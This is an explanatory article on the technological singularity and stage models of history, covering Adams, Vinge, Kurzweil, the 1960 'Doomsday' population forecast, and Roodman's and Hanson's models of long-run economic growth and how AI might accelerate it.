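# The technological singularity and stages of civilisation as ways of placing AI in long-run history

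## What do "singularity" and "stages of civilisation" mean?

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technical change, usually driven by artificial intelligence (AI), becomes too fast or too strange for human affairs to continue as before. A stage model divides history into an ordered series of levels or epochs, such as hunting, farming and industry. Writers often use one or the other as their general picture of history when they discuss where AI belongs in it and what should come next.

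The idea of a singularity is about how fast change happens, and its proponents often attach a date to it. A stage model describes kinds of society, or kinds of life, and the order in which they appear, and may not include dates. The two ideas, both older than the computer, are easy to combine because a series of ever shorter stages appears to converge on a point in time.

### The senses of "singularity"

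In mathematics and physics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or a theory stops giving usable answers. Writers on technology borrowed the word for several different things. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) describes it broadly as an event or phase that will radically change human civilisation. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature and judged three of them to be the main groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, had already distinguished much the same three in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, giving each a modest "core" claim and a much bolder "strong" one.

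Accelerating change is the most familiar meaning of "singularity". Its core claim is that technological advances speed up further advances, so change is faster now than 500 years ago and was faster then than 5,000 years ago, while people still expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lives. The strong claim adds that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict when a given invention will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 is an example.

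Yudkowsky calls the limit to prediction the event horizon. The argument is that human brains have produced all social and technical progress so far, so minds better than human ones would make a future different in kind. In the strong version, that future is absolutely unpredictable, because anyone who could foresee what a superhuman mind will do would have to be at least as intelligent. Yudkowsky gives the example of IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. To know where it would move, a spectator would have to play as well as it did. But the strong claim goes too far, since a spectator who cannot foresee a given move can still forecast that Deep Blue will win. Prediction can also fail without a superhuman mind. Sandberg describes a market model by Hamacher in which price and quantity adjust to each other in turn. For some supply and demand curves the sequence is chaotic, so small errors in the starting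 figures grow exponentially and forecasts eventually become worthless.

An intelligence explosion is a runaway rise in machine intelligence, set off by machines that can design better machines. The loop could also start with people. Yudkowsky imagines people with brain–computer interfaces using their improved minds to design the next generation of interfaces. The strong version of the claim is that each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that progress then runs at the speed of transistors.

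A finite-time singularity, by contrast, is a date at which a growing quantity in an equation reaches infinity. Several researchers fitted world population to a curve of this type, N = C/(T − t), in which the population N goes to infinity as the year t approaches T. Population stopped following the curve after about 1970. Few people, if any, think that progress could literally become infinite, and Sandberg complains that critics dismiss every kind of technological singularity as unphysical because they mistake it for this one. He also defends the equations, pointing out that theories of gravity contain singularities too, and that physicists take them to mark where the theory no longer applies. On the same reading, T is the latest moment at which the equation could still be right, so something must change before then, but the equation can't be used to predict what.

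The core claims of Yudkowsky's three schools support one another, but their strong claims conflict. For example, someone might make predictions about 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts both the event horizon, which rules out such predictions, and the intelligence explosion, after which progress should outrun the old curve. Evidence about one sense of "singularity" also doesn't always apply to another. Long-run data on population or output can help assess claims about a process that has been under way for centuries. As Sandberg points out, such data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, because neither has to show up in the past.

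In another sense on Sandberg's list, the singularity is the inflexion point of an S-curve, when progress is fastest and begins to slow. If there are only finitely many useful facts about nature, that point would fall within a historically brief transition from almost no technology to all possible technology. Yudkowsky objects that this is only a definition, with no argument about what follows from it. The definition still shows that "singularity" can mean the start of a plateau as well as a take-off.

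### From Adams to Kurzweil

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea back to the American historian Henry Adams. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, Adams measured progress by world coal output, which had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against the power of ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could hire the use of 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough. He had no statistics from before about 1820, and admitted that for the eighteenth century "theory may assume what it likes". He still extended the law back to the stone arrowhead and forward to the year 2000, when he predicted that every American would know how to control unlimited power.

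Five years later Adams added stages in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", a January 1909 essay that appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He compared the history of thought to the passage from ice to water to steam, and supposed that each phase's length in years is the square root of the previous one's. In his scheme, a Religious Phase of 90,000 years gave way in 1600 to a Mechanical Phase of 300 years. An Electric Phase would last about seventeen and a half years, until 1917, and an Ethereal Phase about four, bringing thought "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the Mechanical Phase ran a century longer, thought would reach that limit around 2025.

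The dates depend on the arbitrary choice of years as the unit. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, whose square root is 60, so applying the same rule to months ends the Electric Phase in 1905 and completes the whole series before Adams wrote the essay. Adams treated his rule as an experiment. He allowed that thought might settle into a long stationary period, or that the forces it had released might transform it.

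The word "singularity" came later. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their known form. The wording is Ulam's summary, although later writers often quote it as von Neumann's own. Ulam did not mention intelligent machines in this passage. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), without using the word "singularity". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the century.

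Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as his first attempt at the idea in print. In the piece, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he predicted that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a point as hard to see into as the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He was thinking partly of science fiction, in which realistic stories about the far future had become impossible to write. In a 1995 interview on record at Elon University, he said that he chose the word because things beyond that point are completely unknowable.

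Vinge (1993) gave a fuller statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the singularity was unavoidable if it was possible, because every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. He also said the singularity would never happen if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. In that case, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work.

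Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Yudkowsky calls Vinge's event horizon the original meaning of the term. That is true of the singularity as an event involving superhuman minds, but Ulam's sentence is a quarter of a century older and reads more naturally as a description of accelerating change that leads to a limit.

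Kurzweil brought the word to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and changed its meaning again, from a point beyond which nobody can foresee events to a period that can be dated and described in advance. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, quotes Kurzweil's definition, a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, and says that it does not entirely agree with Vinge's. Kurzweil expected human and machine intelligence to merge in that period, and he dated it to 2045 by extending what he takes to be a law of accelerating returns. He kept the date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

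### Stage models

Adams took his phases from earlier theorists of society. Around 1830 the French philosopher Auguste Comte began teaching that human thought passes through three stages: theological, metaphysical and "positive", or scientific. Later in the century the American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan ranked societies as savage, barbarous or civilised, marking the boundaries by inventions such as pottery, iron smelting and the alphabet. Critics of Comte objected that all three of his stages had always coexisted. Adams replied that the residue of a distillation also contains every original ingredient. That is true, but it means that the boundary between two stages is a matter of proportion, and someone has to decide how large a change counts as a new stage.

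Stage models in current writing about AI differ mainly in how they draw that line. The economist Robin Hanson divides the past into growth modes, long periods in which the world economy grows at one characteristic exponential rate. AI would start a new mode if it made the economy grow at a much faster rate. Other writers, including Kurzweil, list milestones such as the first cells, the first tools and the printing press, and study how the gaps between them shrink. These milestones share no single measure, so the results depend heavily on who chooses them.

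The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by the power they use, at the level of a planet, a star or a galaxy. It doesn't specify how long a civilisation stays at one level or whether it ever reaches the next. Biologists use the term "major evolutionary transitions" for changes in how life stores and passes on information, or in what counts as an individual, as in the origin of multicellular organisms. Sandberg discusses a closely related idea, the metasystem transition, in which separate systems join under a new level of control, often specialise, and come to depend on the larger whole. Some theorists extend the pattern to humanity and expect a global super-organism. Sandberg cautions that the model is largely qualitative, and that the transition is undefined without an account of how the component systems behave. The model can suggest by analogy what a coming change might be like, but not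 how fast it would happen.

### Three growth curves

Claims about pace depend on the shape of the growth curve, and three shapes are common. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate is proportional to the quantity's size, so when the quantity doubles, its percentage growth rate doubles too. An S-curve, or logistic curve, is almost exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling.

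If X is the quantity and X′ is its increase per unit of time, exponential growth is X′ = gX and hyperbolic growth is X′ = gX². The S-curve is X′ = r(K − X)X, where K is the ceiling. In the table, all three quantities start at 100 and initially grow at 2 per cent a year, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 500.

| Year | S-curve | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 110 | 111 | 111 |
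| 10 | 122 | 122 | 125 |
| 20 | 146 | 149 | 167 |
| 30 | 173 | 182 | 250 |
| 40 | 202 | 223 | 500 |
| 49 | 230 | 266 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 376 | 739 | no value |
| 200 | 487 | 5,460 | no value |

After ten years the highest figure is less than 3 per cent above the lowest, and a small error of measurement would hide the difference. The S-curve and the exponential stay close for much longer, and are still within a tenth of each other at year 40. The S-curve adds more each year than the year before until about year 55, when it passes half its ceiling. At year 40, growth is therefore speeding up in absolute terms on all three curves, and an observer who noticed this would learn very little about year 100. Percentage growth rates distinguish the curves sooner. At year 20 they are about 1.8, 2.0 and 3.3 per cent, but an observer needs data good enough to measure a rate and not just a level.

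The hyperbolic column ends at year 50 because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 25 years, the next 12.5, the next 6.25, and so on. These times add up to 50 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period. The curve therefore has a finite value at every date before year 50 and reaches infinity at year 50.

Growth can also be superexponential, with a percentage rate that rises as the quantity grows, without ever reaching infinity. In Sandberg's example, X′ = (1 + log X)X, the doubling time keeps shrinking but X stays finite. If the logarithm is squared, the finite-time singularity returns. No historical record is likely to be precise enough to distinguish the two equations, so a forecaster's date for the singularity usually results from the choice of formula.

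Physics gives a reason to expect S-curves where growth needs material resources. Even if a civilisation spread through space at the speed of light, the volume it could reach would grow only with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential. Sandberg thinks a ceiling is less certain for knowledge or culture. Growth in one technology can also level off without overall growth doing so, because a new technology may take over. Kurzweil relies on such a succession, which Fisher and Severini describe as a cascade of S-curves that adds up to exponential growth. Adams had seen both possibilities in 1904, when he wrote that if the mind behaved like a vegetable, it must reach its limits of growth.

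### Fast change and discontinuous change

A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend. If a machine's performance has grown by 2 per cent a year for decades and then rises by 22 per cent in a single year, that rise is a discontinuity, because it amounts to about ten years of progress at the earlier rate. A technology that doubles in performance every year for ten years improves far faster, ending about a thousand times better than it began, but it has no discontinuity because each year's gain follows the trend.

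Writers on the singularity often confuse exponential growth with growth that runs away at a particular moment. Vinge expected the old rules to disappear "perhaps in the blink of an eye, an exponential runaway". Exponential growth has no such moment. On an ordinary graph the curve seems to turn sharply upwards at some date, but that date depends on the scale, and stretching the vertical axis makes it earlier. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal percentage gains, the same growth is a straight line.

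Whether a jump counts as a discontinuity depends on the trend one compares it with. Someone who watched the hyperbolic column of the table for twenty years and took it for an exponential would expect about 316 at year 45. The actual value is 1,000, which this person would report as a dramatic break, while someone who had recognised the hyperbola would report nothing unusual.

Steady progress in machine intelligence can also look sudden because human intelligence spans a narrow range. Sandberg formalises a scenario suggested by Yudkowsky, in which human intelligence stays fixed while machine intelligence rises in a straight line from far below. If every human scored between 100 and 105 on some scale, a machine that started at zero and gained one point a year would seem hopelessly stupid for a century, then pass all of humanity in five years. The effects on human work and institutions could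 be abrupt even though the machine improved at a constant rate.

A forecast therefore needs separate evidence for speed and for a discontinuity. Growth rates and doubling times are evidence of speed, while a discontinuity has to be shown by a measured departure from a trend established beforehand. People who agree on one can disagree on the other. Yudkowsky has argued for a sudden leap by a single self-improving system, while Hanson expects very fast change that is more gradual and spread across the economy. The AI researcher Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion very likely but predicts a slow take-off.

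## Does the long record of growth point to a singularity?

Over most of the reconstructed historical record, world population and world output grew faster as they became larger. Gross world product, the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year, doubled between 2000 and 2019, while its earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. Several researchers have fitted equations to this acceleration and found that the equations reach infinity in the twenty-first century. The best-known predicted date is 13 November 2026, but population growth has been slowing since the late 1960s. The idea behind the equations is that more people produce more ideas, which support more people. This helps explain why the forecast failed and why some people expect AI to make growth accelerate again.

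### How a rising growth rate leads to a date

Suppose that the growth rate of a quantity N is s times N to the power B. The number s sets the scale, and B measures how strongly size feeds back into growth. The increase per unit of time, N′, is the growth rate times N, so N′ = sN^(1+B). If B is zero, the growth rate is always s and growth is exponential. If B is above zero, dividing both sides by N^(1+B) and integrating gives

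N^(−B) = N₀^(−B) − sBt,

where N₀ is the value at time zero. The right-hand side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the date t* = N₀^(−B)/(sB). When N^(−B) reaches zero, N is infinite, so t* is a finite-time singularity. Written in terms of the time remaining, the solution is N = [sB(t* − t)]^(−1/B). For B = 1 this becomes N = C/(t* − t), with C = 1/s, which is the hyperbola of the previous section. Its growth rate is 1/(t* − t), or 2 per cent a year when 50 years remain and 10 per cent when ten remain.

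Any positive B has this effect because each doubling of N multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so the next doubling takes only 2^(−B) times as long. With B = 1, doubling times halve, as already described. With B = 0.55, each doubling takes 68 per cent as long as the last, and all the doublings together take 3.2 times as long as the first. Even with B = 0.1 the total is finite, at about 15 times the first doubling, so weak feedback only delays the singularity.

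### More people, more ideas, more people

In most animal populations, crowding slows growth. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that humans might be different because they communicate. People who can form coalitions don't only compete with one another but also act together, like a single player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition may play better. In the same year, the economist Simon Kuznets pointed out that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries can benefit everyone. Any number of people can use an idea at the same time, so although twice as many farmers need twice as much land, crop rotation has to be discovered only once.

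The economist Michael Kremer turned the argument into a model in 1993, building on work by the demographer Ronald Lee. David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, describes the model in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). Kremer generally assumed that income per person stayed at subsistence level, as Thomas Malthus had argued. In the model, whenever technology improved, people had more surviving children until income fell back to that level.

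Let output be A·N^α, where A is technology, N is population and α is below 1 because land is fixed. Income per person is then A·N^(α−1), which stays constant only if population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If α is two-thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people. If each person also has the same chance of a useful idea, technology grows at a rate proportional to N, and so does population, which is the hyperbolic case, B = 1.

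Kremer fitted the relationship to population estimates going back a million years and obtained values for B of 1.03 and 1.22 in two versions. Roodman, using another statistical method and starting in 10,000 BCE, found only 0.56 for population. The feedback is well above zero in all these estimates, but its strength is uncertain, and so is its mathematical form. In Lee's earlier model, population and technology also drive each other, but their growth rates depend on the logarithms of their levels, so growth can accelerate for ever without reaching infinity at any date. The feedback between people and ideas is therefore a better reason to expect acceleration than to expect a singularity.

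### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the formula

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the date in years. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent. The fraction 0.87 of a year falls on 13 November, but naming a day was a joke, since the margin of error was five and a half years either way. They also worked out how well earlier rulers could have done with the evidence of their own times. Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, they calculated, and Napoleon to within 30.

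The table applies the formula to the start of each year. The actual figures come from Roodman's population series, except for the rounded 2020 figures.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth by formula (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.04 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 1987 | 4.66 | 5.01 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.08 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14 | 1 |

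The formula required population growth to keep rising, but growth peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). The population still stayed above the formula's curve until the early 1990s, because it had started above it and a lower growth rate takes time to affect the total. The systems theorist Stuart Umpleby's list of follow-ups in *Science* includes a 1987 item called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which was correct about the total even though the growth rate had begun to fall almost twenty years earlier. For the start of 2026, the formula gave 205 billion people, while the actual population was a little over 8 billion.

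The subtitle of the 1960 paper forecast an infinite population only if growth continued as it had for two thousand years. *Mathematical Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History* interprets this to mean that the old pattern was about to end. The 1960 authors wanted people to end it deliberately, and proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social control mechanism that would hold population constant by reducing the average family to just over two children. Worldwide fertility did fall, from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

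### How falling fertility broke the loop

According to Time's 1960 report *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, the forecast would come true only if humanity avoided large-scale disaster such as nuclear war, built a cooperative world society, found an unlimited supply of food, and kept multiplying at an ever faster rate. Population growth slowed because people had fewer children as they became richer, not because of nuclear war or worldwide famine.

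In Kremer's model, extra output leads to a larger population, but this link failed in the twentieth century. Roodman cites an explanation by the economist Oded Galor, in which better technology raises the demand for skills, so parents have fewer children and spend more on educating each one. Technology kept improving and output kept growing, but the gains went increasingly into income per person, so the number of people who could come up with new ideas no longer grew in proportion to the economy.

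The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, re-examines the population record with data up to 2023 and divides it into periods instead of fitting one curve to all of it. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential and so slow that population took about 3,000 years to triple. Growth then accelerated gently, on a path that would have taken population to infinity in the year 3130. The hyperbola of the 1960 paper fits only the period from 1700 to 2000, and its singularity falls in 2030.

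On this account, the number of people added each year quadrupled around 1700, when one regime replaced the other. Yakovenko attributes the change to fossil fuels, and finds that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. The proportionality doesn't establish which caused which, and he thinks each contributed to the other. If the rate did change that much, population size cannot have been the only thing that determined it, because an unchanging feedback loop between people and ideas would not produce a break in 1700.

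Yakovenko's forecast is weaker than his account of the past. He avoids infinity by replacing the end of the hyperbola with a symmetrical peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, after which population falls to 5.82 billion by 2062. The United Nations' medium projection has the peak in the mid-2080s. His last data point, 8.06 billion in 2023, is already within about 2 per cent of his maximum, and growth of only 0.8 per cent a year would pass it in 2026. The decline is even harder to believe. His curve has population shrinking by about 1.4 per cent a year in 2050, but fewer than 1 per cent of the world's people now die each year, so death rates would have to rise a great deal even if nobody had children. He offers no demographic evidence for the steep fall, which comes from the formula he chose to round off the singularity.

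### Roodman's model of world output

If the gains from new ideas now go into income, population no longer measures the whole process. Roodman therefore modelled gross world product, using a series that begins in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. His equation adds two things to the rule derived above:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y · Y^(1+B))dW.

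Y is output. The term δY allows for a constant rate of loss or gain, such as the depreciation of what people have built or learned. The last term adds random shocks, where dW is a tiny step of a continuous random walk and σ sets the size of the shocks. Shocks feed into later growth, so an early invention or plague can change the whole later path of output. In one set of twenty simulated histories, output went to infinity by 3000 BCE in one case and had not done so by 5000 CE in others.

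Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so a doubling of output raises the growth rate by almost half. Starting from 2019, the fitted model gives a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹ that output never explodes, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. The median date for the explosion is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. These figures do not include any uncertainty about whether the equation is the right one.

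The projected date depends on the data he uses. With annual instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950, the median is 2073. The same method applied to population alone gives 2175. Applied to income per person, it fails, since the typical simulated history reaches infinity before 6600 BCE. The most informative variation is a fit to output data that stop in 2000, which gives a median of 2031. Adding the next nineteen years of data makes the median sixteen years later, 2047.

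This is because growth has not sped up as the equation requires. The table below compares actual growth in Roodman's series with the rate his fitted equation gives for output at the start of each period, leaving out the shocks.

| Period | Growth by fitted equation (% a year) | Actual average growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
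| 1960–1970 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0 | 3.6 |

For output at its 2019 level, the equation gives growth of about 7 per cent a year. The forecast of 2047 therefore starts from a growth rate twice the world's actual rate.

Roodman tested the model more formally by fitting it only to the data before a given date and simulating what came next. If the model were right, the actual outcomes would fall evenly across the percentiles of the simulations. Instead, output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of them. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the fits for those years included the earlier part of the industrial revolution. All four results from 1990 onwards were low. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, which makes the industrial revolution a candidate for a discontinuity even against a trend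 that was already accelerating. On a chart with logarithmic scales for both output and the time left until 2047, the industrial revolution looks like a ripple on a straight line, because those scales compress the differences that the test detects.

The early data can't settle much either. Of the 36 figures in the preferred series, 21 are for dates before 1500, and only two of those, for the years 1 and 1000, use a dated estimate of income per person. Roodman assumed a subsistence income for 10,000 BCE and filled in the other dates by assuming that income rose with population. For most of the period, then, the output figures mainly reflect population estimates, and he notes that the compilers of those estimates often copied or adjusted one another's numbers. Hanson fits separate exponential growth modes to much the same history, and the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed the data, doubts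 that they support a hyperbola.

### Infinity as a sign of instability

Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite. He presents the model as an "outside view", a forecast from the long record alone, and contrasts it with an "inside view" based on present conditions. The inside view is that world growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poorer countries will eventually finish catching up with richer ones. Income per person in the United States has grown by a fairly steady 1.7 per cent a year since 1820.

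Roodman's case for taking the outside view seriously comes from growth theory. In the economist Robert Solow's standard model, growth settles at a constant rate because the model takes constant growth in labour and technology as given. Roodman shows that if output can also be invested in labour and technology, as it can in reality, the economy almost always decays or explodes instead of growing steadily. He concludes that economists find it easier to explain accelerating growth than constant growth. But steady growth has been observed for the past two centuries, and the lack of a simple theory for it is only weak evidence that it will end.

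Roodman suggests that the infinity marks the point where something the model leaves out starts to matter. New inventions take time to spread, and delays alone would turn infinity into an enormous but finite number. The model also keeps investment rates fixed, while people change how much they invest as circumstances change. It leaves out natural resources too. When Roodman added a stock of resources that sunlight slowly replenishes and production uses up, the simulated economy took off about a thousand years sooner, then exhausted the resources, and output fell to zero. He chose the numbers for illustration, so the simulation can't be used to estimate how likely a collapse is. It shows that a small change can turn explosive growth into collapse, and he reads the forecast of infinity as a warning that the human economy is unstable in both directions.

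### How AI could restore the loop

A richer world can still build more factories and laboratories, but it no longer has more children, so it doesn't automatically get more researchers. If AI systems could do the work of researchers, a richer world could again get more research labour, by buying chips and electricity. More output would pay for more machine researchers, whose ideas would raise output further. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of another economic explosion. The feedback loop he has in mind runs through the whole economy, unlike the narrower one in which AI speeds up AI research.

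He gives an example of how such a loop accelerates. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the three ordinary inputs doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so each of the four gains four units, going from 2 to 6. Tripling both the ordinary inputs and technology multiplies output by nine, to 36. If technology grew at a fixed rate whatever the economy invested, this spiral would not occur.

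An obvious objection is that ideas are getting harder to find. In Roodman's equations, the technical progress that a given sum buys is proportional to A^φ, where A is the level of technology. He estimates φ at about −3, using American data for 1930–2015 adapted from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Each doubling of technology would then cut the progress from the same spending to an eighth.

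Whether growth can still explode depends on f, the share of production that relies on inputs investment can't increase. If technology affects the productivity of investment only in research, Roodman's condition for explosive growth reduces to (1 − f) + fφ > 0. With φ at −3, f has to be below a quarter. In his illustrative economy, natural resources have a share of 10 per cent and labour, including skills, has 60 per cent. If both are in fixed supply, f is 0.7 and growth can't explode. If machines can replace all human labour, f drops to 0.1 and it can. Automating half of the work would leave f too high, at 0.4. On these figures, AI would have to take over about three-quarters of what people contribute to production before growth could explode.

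That threshold depends on the generous assumption that a plentiful input can always make up for a scarce one, with each input's share of the cost staying the same however scarce it becomes. But if research can't proceed without some human decision or slow experiment, that step would take up a growing share of the cost as everything else became cheaper, and it would limit how fast research could go. The historical record can't settle which case holds, because until now people have always supplied the ideas. A good fit to the past would confirm that the loop worked with human researchers, but not that machines can replace them.

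The argument also assumes that owners keep reinvesting a large part of the extra output, and that φ does not fall much below −3 as research speeds up. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, which limits how quickly output can become research labour. Their demand for energy and materials also matters because a higher share for natural resources raises f even if machines do all the work. Economists have looked in modern data for signs that such a change has begun. One of the clearest would be world growth well above the 3 to 4 per cent of recent decades.

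## Did history move in distinct growth modes, and could AI start another?

The long-run record of economic growth can be read as a smoothly steepening curve or, as Hanson reads it, as a series of distinct growth modes with large jumps in the growth rate between them. Nothing in his model has to reach infinity. But if growth has sped up more than a hundredfold twice before, it might do so again, and Hanson thinks machine intelligence is the most likely cause. He has suggested that world output could then double every week or two.

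### Hanson's three modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted this idea to 54 estimates of gross world product from 2 million BCE to 2000. The figures below come from his May 2000 revision, though he posted a newer version that October.

Hanson's first model treats world output as the sum of several exponential growth modes, each with its own fixed doubling time. A fast mode that starts tiny makes no visible difference for a very long time, then overtakes everything else within a few of its own doublings. Hanson needed four modes, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Three of them look like hunting, farming and industry, but the 58-year mode matches no obvious era. It seems to be needed only because a plain sum switches between modes too abruptly to follow the industrial revolution.

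He therefore tried a more flexible way of combining two modes, x and y, which economists call a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

If a is 1, this is the ordinary sum. The growth rate of C is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. When a is large, the economy switches to the faster mode almost as soon as that mode becomes the larger one. When a is close to zero, the change takes many doublings, and three modes are then enough.

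| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Doublings of world output | Power a of the transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 | unknown |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

The power of 2.4 describes a sharp switch from hunting to farming. Hanson explains the sharpness by saying that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. The switch to industry was much slower. He suggests that farming and industry helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

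Hanson reports an average error of 1.8 per cent for the sum of exponentials, 1.7 per cent for the CES version and 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. These figures are probably averages of squared errors in logarithms, which would make the typical miss about 13 per cent for Hanson's curves and over 30 per cent for the hyperbola. They can hardly be average percentage gaps, because ancient and medieval output in the series fluctuates too much. It falls by 19 per cent between 1100 and 1300, for example, and no combination of growing exponentials can fall. Hanson's curves still fit better, but they have eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has two or three.

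### From six years to two weeks

The economy's doubling time fell 246-fold between hunting and farming, and 144-fold between farming and industry. A similar fall would cut industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 2,300 days, to between 9 and 16 days. Hanson also compares the hunting economy with the growth of animal brains before humans. The largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, so the hunting economy grew about 150 times faster. A speedup of that size would cut industry's doubling time to 15 days.

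He is less sure of the date. If industry multiplied output only as much as hunting or farming did, the next growth mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting the doublings in output give dates between 2067 and 2120.

The transition to a new growth mode would feel abrupt even if, relative to the growth rates involved, it were as gradual as the industrial revolution. Finney (2004), in *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, reposted an essay in which Hanson imagines such a transition. In his scenario, the world economy is growing at 6 per cent a year in 2040. Growth rises to 8 per cent in 2042, just enough for people to notice, then to 14 per cent in 2043, 50 per cent in 2044, 150 per cent in 2045 and 500 per cent in 2046.

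Hanson's confidence varies between versions of his paper. In May 2000 he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a very dramatic change within a century. Holden Karnofsky quotes a version with "could see" instead in the Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth*. In another abstract, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

The forecast also depends on which of his two models one extrapolates. The four-term sum fits almost as well as the CES version, but its doubling times fell by very uneven factors, so the same method gives a next doubling time of between about 18 days and four years. An early announcement, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, gave one month to four years.

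### Why machine intelligence might start a new mode

Most famous inventions did not noticeably change the growth rate. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson argues that diminishing returns explain this, because even a spectacular improvement in one part of the economy does little for the whole. Advanced nanotechnology, for instance, would mainly cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than 10 per cent of American output. Wages, by contrast, make up about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, so an invention that replaced human labour would affect nearly every part of the economy.

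Machines have replaced some workers for centuries without such an effect. Hanson argues that this is because they usually took over some tasks and made the remaining human tasks more valuable, just as mass-producing cars cheaply made designing them more valuable. He pictures tasks as a landscape and machine ability as a rising sea. If many human jobs lie on a plateau, the sea can rise for a long time with little effect, and then a small rise floods all of them.

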